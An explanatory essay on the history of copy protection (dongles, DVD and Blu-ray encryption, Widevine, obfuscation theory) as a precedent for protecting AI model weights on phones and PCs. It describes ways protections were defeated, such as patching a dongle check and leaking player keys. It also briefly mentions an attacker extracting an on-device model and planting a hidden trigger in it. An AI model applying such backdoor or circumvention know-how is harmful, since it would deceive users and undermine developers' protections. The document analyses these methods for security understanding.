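# Copy protection as a precedent for protecting AI model weights on users' devices

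## What is being protected, and from whom

Copy protection covers the technical measures that limit what people can do with their copy of a program, film or game. Publishers have used these measures for more than forty years. The copy has to work on a machine the customer controls, which is a difficulty for nearly all of them. Someone who runs a program on their own computer can also pause it, read its memory, change its instructions and try again, in private and as often as they like.

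AI developers now ship some of their models under the same conditions, on users' devices. Researchers have proposed protecting these models much as some older schemes protected copies. Most of the model sits in ordinary storage, but it gives useless results without input from a small component in protected hardware. How well the history of copy protection predicts whether such schemes will work depends partly on what the owner wants to prevent, which is not always the same for a film studio and a model developer.

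### The models that companies ship

A language model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does. The architecture is a much shorter description of the order in which a computer multiplies and adds them. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model.

In spring 2026, some users of Google's Chrome browser noticed that it had downloaded a multi-gigabyte file, weights.bin, which lets a small Google model, Gemini Nano, run on their own computers. The installed models take up about 4 GB, though Chrome will not start the download unless the machine has roughly 20 GB free (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*). Phone apps carry similar files. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on mobile devices, describes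 the usual package as a file in one of a few standard formats that contains the model's structure, its weights, the form of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as a vocabulary. Standard formats let the phone's software load the model, but they also make the file easy for an attacker to recognise.

Phones, PCs and cars that run models locally are called edge devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) defines them by their limited computing capacity, memory, battery life and storage. Because of these limits, developers train a model elsewhere, often on a large server, and compress it before shipping. They run models on the device for three main reasons: the user's data stays there, answers come faster, and the model works without a connection. Google gives the same reasons, according to *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*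 (Bonggolto, 2026). Rules in healthcare and finance also typically restrict sending sensitive data to outside servers (Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 2026). An app that examines a photograph of a patient's skin for signs of melanoma is therefore easier to offer if the photograph never leaves the phone.

Most of the prominent models that companies shipped this way in 2026 handle everyday text, images and speech.

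- Google lists seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4, by the count of Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*: four in the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables.
- Apple has two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters (another word for weights, near enough) and one with 20 billion. The larger sits whole in the device's flash storage, and the device uses between 1 and 4 billion of its parameters at a time.
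- Microsoft's *KB5096573*, a support note, describes Phi Silica, a small model that summarises and rewrites text on certain Windows PCs. In June 2026 Microsoft announced two more, including Aion 1.0 Plan, which can reason through a task and operate other software.

Some of these models contain little that is secret. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) calls Gemma 4 the foundation of the new Gemini Nano, and Google (2026) offers Gemma 4 to anyone under the open Apache licence. A person who extracted Gemini Nano 4 from a phone would get Google's further optimisations but perhaps little else that they could not download. Microsoft also planned to put an open-source Aion model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, according to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026). Protecting weights is worthwhile only where the developer has kept them private and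 the model does something that free ones do not.

### An attacker who holds the machine

Ordinary computer security defends a machine's owner against outsiders, but copy protection has to treat the owner as a possible attacker. Hostile hardware here means a machine that whoever has it can inspect and alter, except for its protected parts. Few customers would try to break the protection, but one who succeeds can pass the result to everyone else.

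Huang and colleagues classify attackers on phones by what they can access. An input-level attacker can only choose what to feed the model. A model-level attacker can access the stored file. An execution-level attacker can observe the device while the model runs, for instance by reading its memory. Someone who has the phone can be all three at once, so encrypting the file protects the model only partly. The processor ordinarily needs the actual weights to run the model, so a decrypted copy has to exist somewhere on the device during that time. Huang and colleagues say that protection has to cover every form the model takes after it ships, including those in memory.

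A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Examples include Arm TrustZone, common on phones, and Intel SGX. Code inside a TEE can hold a secret or carry out a calculation that the device's owner is not supposed to see, even if the owner controls everything else on the device. A developer can run the whole model outside the TEE, run all of it inside, or split it so that only selected layers or weights are protected. Running the whole model inside is often impractical because the protected area is usually small and often lacks access to the graphics and neural processors that make a model fast enough to use, so most of the research concerns ways of splitting the work.

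A TEE is also only as good as its isolation, which numerous studies have bypassed. A lock may have no published attack simply because few people have tried to break it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that about half of the defences addressed model theft, compared with roughly a quarter of the attack papers.

### What the owner can hold back

Since the customer's machine is open to inspection, the owner's remaining option is to leave something out of the protected artefact (the program, film, game or model that ships) and keep it somewhere the customer cannot reach. That place may be a TEE, a separate device or a distant server. The thing left out can be any of the following, in rising order of strength:

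1. A yes-or-no answer. A program checks for a dongle, a small device plugged into the computer, and refuses to start without it.
2. A decryption key. A disc carries encrypted video, and a licensed player holds the key that makes it watchable.
3. A correction needed during every run. In CoreGuard, a proposed lock for language models, an authorization module in the TEE transforms data partway through each run, and the stored weights give useless results without it.
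4. The whole computation. Apple's most capable models stay on servers, and the phone sends a request and receives an answer.

The order reflects what an attacker still lacks after copying everything within reach. If the owner withholds only a yes-or-no answer, the attacker lacks nothing, because the program on the disk is complete and someone able to edit it can make it continue as if the answer had been yes. A missing key is a real obstacle to someone who has only the file, but once the key has been used, a complete, usable copy exists on the machine. If every run needs a correction from an authorization module, the complete model never appears in memory, so the attacker must either keep the module attached or work out what it does. If the whole computation happens elsewhere, the attacker gets only the outputs.

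This ranking compares designs, and a careful implementation of a weaker design can outlast a careless implementation of a stronger one. The correction also varies the most of the four. It might be a simple fixed adjustment that an attacker could infer from a few examples, or it might be a large part of the program. The security of any lock of this type therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to learn the correction by watching what enters and leaves the protected hardware.

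### What theory promises with protected hardware and without it

Cryptographers took up the general problem in the 1980s. Goldreich (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Software Protection*, began from the claim that protection against duplication "must use some hardware measures", because anyone can duplicate software that has no physical protection. Selling a sealed special-purpose computer for every program would work but cost far too much. Goldreich therefore studied a compromise in which a small shielded processor containing a secret key is attached to ordinary memory that holds the encrypted program. The attacker can run the program on any input, watch every memory access and tamper with the memory's contents.

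The definition of success compares a person who has the encrypted program and the shielded processor with a person who has only an oracle, an imaginary device that takes an input and returns the program's output, running time and memory use. The scheme protects software if the second person can efficiently work out everything the first can. An attacker who has the protected program then learns only what its inputs, outputs, running time and memory use reveal.

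Encryption alone does not meet this standard. It hides the contents of memory, but an observer can still see which locations the processor visits and in what order, which can reveal the program's structure, such as its loops. Goldreich described the problem as a game in which a magician keeps marked balls in closed boxes and must fetch whichever ball an assistant secretly names, while an onlooker watches which boxes the magician reaches into. Reaching into every box each time reveals nothing but is far too slow. Goldreich found a faster method that runs a program of *t* steps, using a memory of size *m*, with fewer than *t* · *m*^ε accesses, for any fixed ε above zero. Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1995), in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, reduced the slowdown to a power of a logarithm and proved that any method of this kind must have at least a logarithmic slowdown.

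These results are strong, but they depend on particular assumptions. Goldreich's proof needs one-way permutations, a standard cryptographic tool that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. It also assumes that the shield holds, so it does not cover attacks that open the processor or measure its power use. Every step of the program runs inside the shield, with only storage outside. In terms of the list above, Goldreich and Ostrovsky's ideal holds back the whole computation, even though the chip is in the customer's home. A locked model on a phone has much weaker protection, because unprotected processors do most of the arithmetic where the user can observe it. The theorem does not show that such a lock fails, but containing some protected hardware is not enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

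Obfuscation aims to do without the hardware by scrambling the program so thoroughly that reading it is no help. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper first presented in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) tested this idea against a comparable ideal, the "virtual black box", under which anything one can efficiently compute from the scrambled program, one could also efficiently compute by only submitting inputs to the original and seeing the outputs. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

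The core of the argument is a pair of programs. The first contains two long secret numbers and outputs the second number if given the first, and zero otherwise. The second program takes a program as input and outputs 1 if that program turns the first secret number into the second. Someone who can only submit inputs will almost never guess the first number, so they cannot distinguish the first program from one that always outputs zero. Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can tell the difference by running the second program on the first and getting a 1. Scrambling cannot prevent this, because a scrambled program must still behave like the original. Barak and colleagues then combine the pair into single programs whose entire source code anyone can recover from the code of any working version, though queries alone reveal almost nothing about it.

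The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and it holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time. It extends to obfuscators that only approximately preserve what a program does. Under further assumptions, it also covers programs as simple as circuits with a few layers of threshold gates, which closely resemble artificial neurons. The simple, regular form of neural networks therefore doesn't by itself exempt them from the result. However, Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and nobody trains a language model to recognise its own code and reveal a secret. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but leaves open whether some method could hide the weights of an ordinary model, and whether a weaker kind of unintelligibility might be good enough in practice.

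### Three aims that come apart

A perfect obfuscator for language models, if one were found, would make the weights unreadable but would not protect a company against unlicensed copies. An obfuscated program does everything the original does, so the model would still run on any computer that had a copy of the file.

Protecting a model can have three aims. The first, and the closest to traditional copy protection, is to prevent off-device use, so that a copied model does not work without its authorization module. The second is to hide the exact weights, partly because knowing them helps with other attacks. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts a traffic-sign model from an app, plants a hidden trigger in it and puts it back, so that a specially marked sign causes the wrong response. The third is to keep a rival from obtaining the same abilities by any route, which may well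 matter most to a developer that spent heavily on training.

A protection scheme can keep a model's exact weights secret and still fail to prevent off-device use. An attacker might build a surrogate model that matches the original's performance but has different weights and doesn't need the authorization module. Whether this counts as a break depends on whether the scheme was meant to prevent off-device use or only to keep the weights secret, so a claim that it is secure means little until its designers say which.

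Preventing a rival from gaining the same abilities is the hardest of these to achieve, because a useful model has to give answers, and a competitor can train another model on them (distillation). Goldreich explicitly set this problem aside, with a definition of protection that requires nothing when a program is already easy to reconstruct. Barak and colleagues note in passing that if a function is hard to learn from queries, nobody with query access alone can feasibly produce an equivalent program. Perfect protection of the weights would therefore protect a model's abilities only to the extent that they are hard to learn from its answers. Neither theory establishes how hard that is for a language model, and the same question applies to models that never leave their owner's servers.

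## Hardware dongles

Software companies have sold programs with dongles, or plug-in devices, since about 1980. Dongles are the closest commercial precedent for the authorization modules that researchers now propose for language models. Early dongles supplied only a single signal, but over the decades designers moved more into the device, including working pieces of the program.

### From the Commodore PET to USB keys

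Neatorama's *Wacky Anti-Piracy Methods of Yore* (2009) names Wordcraft, a word processor for the Commodore PET, as the first program to use a dongle, in 1980. The year is uncertain, because Ismail's *Does anyone have WordCraft written by Peter Dowson and Mike Lake (UK)* dates it to about 1978 or 1979.

The usual alternative to a dongle was to protect the disk, for example with a deliberate read error that the program looked for when it started. An article from the Commodore years, reposted as *Unveiling Part1* (2019), advised against disk protection because a scheme that relied on a single read error could be broken within five minutes. It favored dongles, which gave the manufacturer "at least a fighting chance". Dongles also suited customers better. A software developer posting in the same newsgroup thread as Miller (1984) noted that the dongle for the PaperClip word processor prevented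 piracy while still allowing backups, since customers could copy the disk freely but had only one dongle.

The simplest dongles gave a fixed response. The whole program was stored on the computer, and it checked the port for a particular signal before continuing. An attacker could edit out that check, or leave the program alone and imitate the dongle. The developer in the 1984 thread mentioned "shorting" a dongle, which means joining its contacts with a wire, and suggested countering this with a chip containing a code or serial number.

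Imitating the dongle in software is called emulation. Its practical advantage over editing the program to remove the check is that the next update brings the check back, whereas an emulator can keep working through updates as long as the program expects the same responses.

Later keys had memory in which a vendor could store a serial number, an expiry date, or a list of the features a customer had paid for. *Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods* (Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius, 2011) tested a key with a unique identification number and 128 bytes of storage. The whole program still stayed on the computer. The stored data had to travel from the key to the program, so an attacker could record the data on the way and have an emulator play them back.

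Challenge and response makes recordings much less useful. The program sends the key a number that changes every time, and the key combines it with a secret and returns the result. If the program checks the answer by repeating the calculation, it must also contain the secret, and an attacker who finds it can write an emulator. If the program instead contains a list of challenges and their answers, the attacker can copy the list. Digital signatures avoid both problems, because a program can check a signature without being able to produce one. To emulate the key, an attacker must then get the secret out of its chip, and some vendors made that harder by using the kind of chip that banks put in smart cards. None of this stops someone from editing the program to ignore the answer, and Liutkevicius and colleagues point out that encrypting the traffic between program and key doesn't stop it either.

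If the program's code is encrypted, the file on disk is unreadable until the hardware key unlocks it. Thales' *License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy*, an account by a company that sells such keys, recommends this design over a simple check for the key, which a skilled person could remove in "just a couple of hours". But the program must be decrypted in memory to run, just as an encrypted model must, and an attacker with one genuine key can save it from there. Thales lists it as a benefit that a pirate would need physical access to the key at least once, but if the product is on general sale, the pirate can get a key by buying one copy. Designers can decrypt the program in small pieces and erase each piece after use, which slows down both the copying and the program.

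The most advanced keys have their own processor and run some of the program's functions themselves. The program sends data to the key and gets back a result, and the code for those functions never reaches the computer. An attacker can't simply remove the call, because the program needs the result. They have to extract the code from the chip or write a replacement. In 1979 Robert Best patented a microprocessor for running encrypted programs, so the idea is as old as the dongle trade. But in 2011 Liutkevicius and colleagues still described keys that run code as quite new, and simpler kinds remained in wide use.

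### A dongle that returned one number

In *Defeating a 40-year-old copy protection dongle*, Brant (2026) describes helping an accounting firm move off software it had used for four decades. The firm ran it on a Windows 98 computer with a dongle in the printer port. The accounting programs were written in RPG, a business language from IBM's older machines, and a compiler from Software West converted them into PC programs. The compiler needed the dongle and copied its own dongle check into every program it produced, so the accounting programs needed the dongle too.

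The dongle check was a 144-byte routine that sent a series of values to the port, read the replies and combined them into a single number. Brant noticed that the rest of the program passed nothing into this routine, so its result with a genuine dongle must always be the same. The routine's code determined half of the number, and a script tried all 256 possibilities for the other half. Replacing the whole exchange with the correct number took a change of four bytes, and the software then ran without the dongle. The other programs in the compiler package contained an identical routine, and the altered compiler copied the altered routine into everything it compiled.

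It is hard to tell from this how good the dongle was. Its manufacturer appears to have held several patents on software protection, and Brant allows that Software West may have used a capable device badly. The strength of a key depends on what the program asks of it, and a developer in a hurry can reduce an expensive key to a fixed response. (Brant also allows that the protection might resurface somewhere else in the software.)

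The firm was still plugging in the dongle when Brant arrived, although a four-byte change would have removed the need for it at any time. As far as Brant's account shows, nobody at the firm had tried to make that change.

### Putting a price on a break

Vendors wanted a way to express how strong a dongle was. In *Security Strength Measurement for Dongle-Protected Software* (2007), Piazzalunga, Salvaneschi and colleagues, who worked at the Italian dongle vendor Eutronsec, tried to give security "a clear, simple, and understandable monetization number". According to Liutkevicius and colleagues, they compiled catalogues of attack and defence patterns and built an attack tree, which puts the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into alternative routes, each with its own steps. If every step has an estimated cost, the cheapest complete route gives a single figure for the product. Piazzalunga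 and colleagues found that their model's results were quite similar to those of real attempts to crack protected software, although Liutkevicius and colleagues complain that they gave few details of those trials beyond the defences used and the time each crack took.

Expressing the cost of a crack in money lets a vendor compare it with the price of a licence. Suppose a program costs $500 and a crack would take a specialist two weeks, at $2,000 a week. Few people would spend $4,000 to avoid paying $500. But a company that wanted the program on 400 computers would save almost $200,000, so the same protection would be far too weak. The comparison also doesn't apply to people who crack programs as a hobby and give the results away, because they don't weigh the cost against the price of a licence. Once one of them succeeds, other people can use the program for free.

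Liutkevicius and colleagues wrote C++, .NET and Java versions of a small program that checked a dongle's identification number, then timed how long it took them to defeat the check with widely available tools. The C++ version took about 10 minutes and the other two about 5 each. Obfuscation made little difference (3 to 8 minutes), because an obfuscator cannot rename the functions in the dongle maker's library, and an attacker can use those names to find the check. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, raised the time for C++ to about 15 minutes. They unpacked the program with a tool from the internet written for older versions of the same packer. With general tools, they could not open the .NET version that was both obfuscated and packed.

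These times are a lower limit, because the researchers were attacking their own small program and knew what to look for, while a commercial product can have many checks in unexpected places. The history of the game *Dungeon Master* suggests that extra checks can delay an attacker for much longer than the few minutes Liutkevicius and colleagues expected. According to *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3* (Maher, 2016), the game's 1987 Atari ST version used a specially made disk instead of a dongle and tested for it from about half a dozen places, one of them inside the graphics file. A failed test had no visible effect until the game became unstable some minutes later. Crackers needed more than a year to find every check, and by then most of the game's sales had been made. Maher considers this a rare exception, as most schemes of the time lasted a day or two.

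### Keys that run part of the program

Liutkevicius and colleagues believed that keys that execute code would be very hard to break, but they did not test one and said the question needed more research. They reasoned that the attacks in their experiment, which all worked by finding the call to the key and skipping it, would fail if the program needed the key's result. That is correct, but someone with a genuine key can also send it inputs and record the outputs for as long as they like. Whether this black-box access is enough to replace the key depends on the function inside it.

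If the key answers 1,000 requests a second and its function takes a 16-bit number as input, an attacker can record the answers to all 65,536 possible inputs in about a minute and replace the key with a lookup table. Recording every answer would take about 50 days for a 32-bit input and more than 500 million years for a 64-bit input. These times could be much shorter in practice, because a program may only ever use a small share of the possible inputs.

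A large input does not protect a function with a simple structure. For example, a function might take 100 numbers, multiply each by its own secret factor, and add the products and a secret constant. There are too many possible inputs to list, but 101 well-chosen requests are enough to work out every secret, because each answer gives one linear equation in the 101 unknowns. Brant's dongle was the extreme case because its function took no input, so there was only one answer to learn.

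Ciphers resist this, because cryptographers design them so that no practical number of requests reveals the secret. But an accounting package can do little with a scrambled number except compare it with something or use it to decrypt something. An attacker can remove the comparison, and decryption leaves a readable copy in memory. To gain the full benefit, a designer needs a function that does real work for the program, is hard to learn from its outputs, runs quickly enough on a small chip and has no obvious substitute. If the dongle calculates sales tax, for example, any programmer can write the same function from the published rates without studying the dongle's outputs.

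The arithmetic is not decisive for functions that keep a record of earlier inputs or treat rare inputs differently. An attacker's replacement for such a function could work for months and then fail, for example at the end of the tax year. Still, these keys are much harder to defeat only if their functions are well chosen. Goldreich's definition of protection includes a similar exception, and the same limit applies to the authorization modules of locked language models.

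Software has one advantage over music and films in copy protection. A column in Sound On Sound, a music-technology magazine, pointed out that listeners hear only what a program produces, so the code can stay hidden while the customer gets the full benefit. Another writer in the magazine took this idea further and proposed hardware that would be both a dongle and an essential part of the signal processing, as the only solution likely to guarantee an end to piracy. Universal Audio's audio effects worked in a similar way, since they needed the company's own processor card. Langford (2009), in *Sounding Off*, judges this arrangement probably very secure for the developer. It was much less attractive to musicians with more than one computer, who had to move the card from one machine to the other.

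### Steinberg's key for Cubase

Steinberg's Cubase, a program for recording and editing music, required a dongle from its launch in 1989, according to MusicTech's *Steinberg is killing its dongle, but why?*. In the 2000s the dongle was a USB key from the German company Syncrosoft, whose technology and development team Steinberg later acquired, as Sweetwater's *Steinberg Acquires Syncrosoft* reports. According to the brief description in hopeinenomena.fi's *A short introduction to Syncrosoft*, the key stored part of the application's code in encrypted form, and the part on the computer had to communicate with the key from time to time to keep the program working.

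Cubase apparently did this very often. In *Version of Cubase that does not use the dongle*, a discussion on Steinberg's own forum, one user remembered Cubase SX2, SX3 and the early releases of Cubase 4 making so many calls to the key that many audio operations seemed to take forever, especially in complex projects. Another remembered waiting three or four seconds after clicking a single button. These are recollections by annoyed customers, and others disagreed. A user in *Dongle from C5 vs the latest version* thought that keys from 2003 onwards were fast enough for Cubase to run about as well as it would have without one.

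*Avoid Dongle Disasters* (Walker, 2008) gives the complaints some support. Walker had no trouble with either of the main brands of key, but reports that moving licences from a pre-2004 Syncrosoft key to a newer one could make some applications more responsive. A faster key could only help if the programs had been waiting for the old one.

There is little reliable evidence about the emulation of the Syncrosoft key in the mid-2000s. Users were arguing about a crack by June 2005. Alndln (2005), in *steinbergs can of worms*, repeated crackers' claims that protection code was slowing down the latest version, but treated them as unproven and suggested testing them by running the same project on old and new versions side by side. Several others in the discussion found the program stable. Participants in the Steinberg forum thread disagreed about whether anyone had cracked Cubase 4 and 5. Walker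 says only that dongles in general had not eliminated cracks. None of these sources explains how an emulator reproduced the part of the program that the key contained, if one did, so the case cannot show whether attackers learned a hidden function from its answers or got around it in some other way.

The harm to paying customers is much better documented. The licences on a key represented the full value of the software, and Walker found that Steinberg and another developer, Waves, required customers whose keys were lost or stolen to buy the software again and claim on their insurance. Ordinary household policies rarely covered more than the price of the key. Langford, a professional producer, flew to a second studio in another country and found that the Syncrosoft key no longer worked. One of the three companies involved sent new codes within an hour, but Steinberg wanted the broken key back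 first, and Langford missed a deadline. MusicTech noted that people who used cracked copies had none of these problems.

Steinberg announced in March 2021 that "the future will be dongle-free" (Sound On Sound, *Steinberg to ditch the dongle*). Cubase 12, released in 2022, replaced the dongle with online activation on up to three computers. Ben Timms, who led the project, explained in KVR Audio's *Steinberg's new licensing system* (2022) that the old system was "creaking at the seams" during product launches, that musicians increasingly worked on laptops, and that making and shipping the keys was wasteful. Sales mattered too, because customers had needed to buy a key before they could try the demo of Cubase Pro (MusicRadar, *Cubase 12 has been confirmed for 2022*). Walden (2022), in *Steinberg Cubase Pro 12*, lists a proper trial version among the benefits of the change.

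Steinberg wanted to give paying customers a better service, "even if that meant placing less emphasis on our anti-piracy measures", and Timms hoped the change would lead some people who had never paid to eventually buy the software. He did not argue that the replacement was harder to crack. Walden, by contrast, assumed that Steinberg now thought it could protect the software effectively without a key.

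Removing the key was slow. In *Steinberg License System Change*, Timms describes a licensing system embedded in many of the company's daily processes and in many interdependent products. Someone might upgrade to Cubase 12 and still need older plug-ins that checked for the key and that Steinberg could not easily rebuild. In November 2021 the company expected the transition to take one to two years, according to KVR Audio's *Steinberg announces new ID-Based licensing system* (2021). It switched the old system off on 20 May 2025, though licences already on a key continue to work, as Sound On Sound's *Steinberg eLicenser support to end in May* explains. Anyone who hopes to replace a protection scheme after it is broken will find this hard if the scheme is built deeply into the product.

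### The customers dongles were meant to stop

Cubase used a dongle for more than thirty years, and a company would not keep buying hardware for that long without some benefit. Many vendors worried less about crackers than about customers who used more copies than they had paid for. Winer, who calls dongles the most punitive form of protection, gives the example of a large company that buys one copy of a program and installs it on 400 computers. Someone in such an office can copy a disk without much thought, but to get around a dongle they would have to find a crack, trust it on the company's machines and leave evidence. According to Maher, some game publishers reasoned similarly about disks in the 1980s and chose basic protection to deter casual copying because they expected experts to break anything stronger.

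The alternatives to dongles were often worse for both developers and users. Langford thought serial numbers were almost a waste of time for developers because so many were circulating on the internet, and that activation codes for a particular computer were much easier to crack than dongles. Walker lists as benefits for users that a dongle moves easily between computers, survives the failure of the computer it is plugged into, and is unaffected by software updates.

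Dongles are now used mainly in markets where these benefits outweigh the nuisance. Thales reports that consumer software rarely uses them. Its typical dongle customers work in high-security places without internet access, make software for specific equipment, or sell many different kinds of licence. Such customers are generally few, identifiable and under contract, so the vendor can also rely on the law.

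### Anti-circumvention law

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits making or supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose, which can include dongle emulators.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on circumvention. From 2003, one exemption covered programs with obsolete dongles that no longer gave access because of malfunction or damage. A dongle counted as obsolete if nobody made it any more or if a repair or replacement was no longer reasonably available. The Librarian renewed this exemption in 2006 and 2010 but did not include it in the 2012 list. It let the owner of a broken dongle bypass it, but did not allow anyone else to sell that owner the means to do so. The dongle in Brant's account still worked, so it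 would not have qualified.

The leading case on dongles, *MGE UPS Systems v. GE Consumer and Industrial* (2010), concerned software for servicing backup power supplies. MGE's technicians needed a dongle to use it. Employees of a servicing company that GE later bought had obtained a copy that worked without one. MGE sued for circumvention under the 1998 Act, copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets. In July 2010 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the circumvention claim on broad grounds. It held that bypassing a measure that only stops someone from viewing or using a work does not violate the Act unless the access also threatens a right that copyright protects. That reasoning would have left many dongles with little protection under the Act, since most control use but let customers copy the files.

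The court withdrew the opinion in September and substituted a narrower one. MGE still lost on this point, but because it had not shown that anyone at GE or the servicing company had removed the dongle requirement. The court held that the ban applies to circumventing a program's protection, not to using the program after someone else has done so. A business that runs a cracked copy may still infringe copyright by making or installing it, and MGE had also sued over that.

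## Encrypted video on DVD, Blu-ray and streaming

The best dongles kept a working part of the program off the user's computer. A film has no such part, so studios encrypt all of it and give the keys only to licensed players. The weakness is that millions of people have a player containing keys at home, and an attacker needs to break into only one.

### DVD and the Content Scramble System

The Content Scramble System (CSS) has protected most commercial DVDs since about 1996. Its keys were only 40 bits long, so a 2004 home computer testing a million keys a second could have tried all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities in a little under two weeks. The designers also kept the cipher secret, so outside cryptographers could not find its flaws before the discs went on sale.

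In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which decrypts DVDs, appeared on a mailing list. Before DeCSS, people who used free operating systems such as Linux could not watch encrypted DVDs, even discs they had paid for. Three people wrote the program, and two of them remain anonymous. Norway prosecuted the third, the programmer Jon Lech Johansen, and the court acquitted him. Frank Stevenson, another Norwegian programmer, independently analysed the DVD cipher and published its weaknesses.

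CSS could not recover from this. Players of the same make shared keys, so if the studios had left a leaked key off new discs, those discs would have stopped working on every player that used it. The keys were also so short that attackers could have calculated others. VideoLAN, the project behind the VLC media player, still maintains a free library for reading CSS discs and released a new version in July 2026. Studios nevertheless kept selling DVDs for many years after the break.

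### How new discs exclude a player

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) followed for Blu-ray and its short-lived rival, HD DVD. A consortium that includes Disney, Intel, Microsoft and Sony runs it through a licensing body, AACS LA. This time the designers published the specification and used a well-studied public cipher with 128-bit keys. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) lists renewability among its aims, meaning that the licensing body can replace keys after a break to protect later releases.

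Every player contains a set of secret device keys. Every disc carries a block of data from which all permitted players calculate the same media key. The media key helps unlock the title key, which decrypts the film. If someone extracts a player's device keys, AACS LA can issue a new block that those keys cannot process.

AACS has room for about two billion sets of device keys, so putting a separately encrypted copy of the media key on the disc for each permitted player could take up 34 GB at 16 bytes a copy, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold. AACS instead arranges the players as the leaves of a tree, with a key at every branching point and every leaf. Each player can work out all the keys except those on the path from its own leaf to the top.

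Suppose there are only eight players. To exclude player 5, AACS LA encrypts the media key with the key at leaf 5, which the other seven players can work out and player 5 cannot. To exclude players 5 and 6, which are neighbours, it uses the key at the point where their branches meet. Players 2 and 7 are far apart, so excluding them takes two entries. Each half of the tree also has its own set of keys, so one entry can admit everyone in the left half except player 2, and the other can admit everyone in the right half except player 7.

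According to AACS LA, each excluded player requires an average of 1.28 entries, so excluding 1,000 scattered players would take about 20 KB of encrypted keys. The players also need little storage, because they calculate lower keys from higher ones with a function that is impractical to reverse.

AACS LA has to know which player's keys have leaked before it can exclude that player. An attacker could hide this by keeping the device keys private and running a website that returns title keys on request. *AACS*, one of a series of posts from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains the countermeasure. AACS LA sends the site a fake disc header that only about half of all players could process, and whether the site returns a key shows which half to search next. In the simplest case, 31 of these tests would identify one player among two billion. The search is harder if the attacker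 has keys from several players or sometimes pretends to fail.

### The leaks of 2007

Attackers started with software players, which ran on ordinary PCs whose owners could inspect the memory. By January 2007 they were publishing title keys, each of which decrypted a single film. In February a member of Doom9, a forum for video enthusiasts, extracted a processing key, which a player calculates from its device keys and uses to calculate the media key. This processing key apparently worked for every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale, because of a quirk in how the authority had chosen the keys. Princeton CITP expected processing keys on later discs to work for only a few films each.

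AACS LA could have excluded the affected software players immediately, but law-abiding customers could not then have played new discs, as Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out. In April the authority announced replacement versions of the software. It also sent legal demands to websites that had published the processing key, and some sites tried to remove it before giving up.

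The first discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May. Some customers got theirs early and confirmed that the tree had blocked the old keys as intended. But on 17 May, five days before the release, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its product to open the new discs too. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the known ones stopped working. *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release* (2007), a mailing-list post relaying an Ars Technica report, mentions that the software worked on preview copies of *The Matrix* trilogy.

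The authority could not respond quickly. Its licence required it to give player manufacturers 90 days' notice before excluding their keys, so they could update their products. Princeton CITP estimated that even without this rule, mastering new discs and getting them into shops would take at least several weeks. Attackers faced no such delay, and could stockpile keys from several players and use them one at a time.

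Some later renewals lasted longer. Dates that enthusiasts collected on forums suggest that an update in April 2008 lasted about five days and another in August failed the day it appeared. Updates that September and October seem to have lasted about six months. These dates record when a tool or key became public, so someone may have broken the later updates privately much earlier.

Suppose AACS LA learns of every break immediately and always takes 90 days to get new discs into shops. If attackers need five days to find each new key, new releases are protected for 5 days out of every 95, or about 5% of the time. If attackers need six months, new releases are protected for about 180 days out of every 270, or two thirds of the time.

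### What a new key cannot protect

Renewal affects only the discs that studios press afterwards. The data on older discs does not change, so a leaked device key still decrypts them. Copies of an already decrypted film play without a key, so the authority cannot block them.

Excluding a player from future discs can expose older ones. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) considers an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret but publishes title keys for a few films a week. If AACS LA excludes the player, the attacker has no more reason for secrecy and may publish the device keys, which would open every older disc. AACS LA may therefore do better to tolerate a few cracked films, and an attacker who understands this can publish few enough to avoid a response. A reader of the post objected that studios should care more about future films than old ones, because most of a release's revenue comes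 in its first days and weeks. AACS LA did exclude the leaked keys in 2007, but this does little to settle the argument because attackers had already published enough to open the older discs.

The value of renewing the protection therefore depends on what the owner has yet to release. A studio that releases a new film every few weeks still benefits from protecting the next one, even if its entire back catalogue has been copied. An AI developer whose model has leaked can protect the successor better, but the leaked model will keep working for whoever has it and may stay useful for years.

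### Streaming and Widevine

A streaming player requests keys from a server over the internet, so the service can refuse keys to a compromised device without waiting for new discs to reach the shops. It still can't recall a film that someone has already decrypted.

Widevine, which Google bought in 2010, protects video for Netflix, Disney+ and many other streaming services. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, cite an estimate that more than five billion devices have it installed. They describe two levels of protection on Android phones, L1 and L3 (Android does not use L2). At L1, the phone decrypts and processes the video inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). At L3, ordinary software does both jobs, and obfuscation hides the keys. Widevine supports high definition only at L1, so a phone without a suitable TEE gets lower-resolution video. An attacker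 who breaks L3 therefore gets a less valuable copy.

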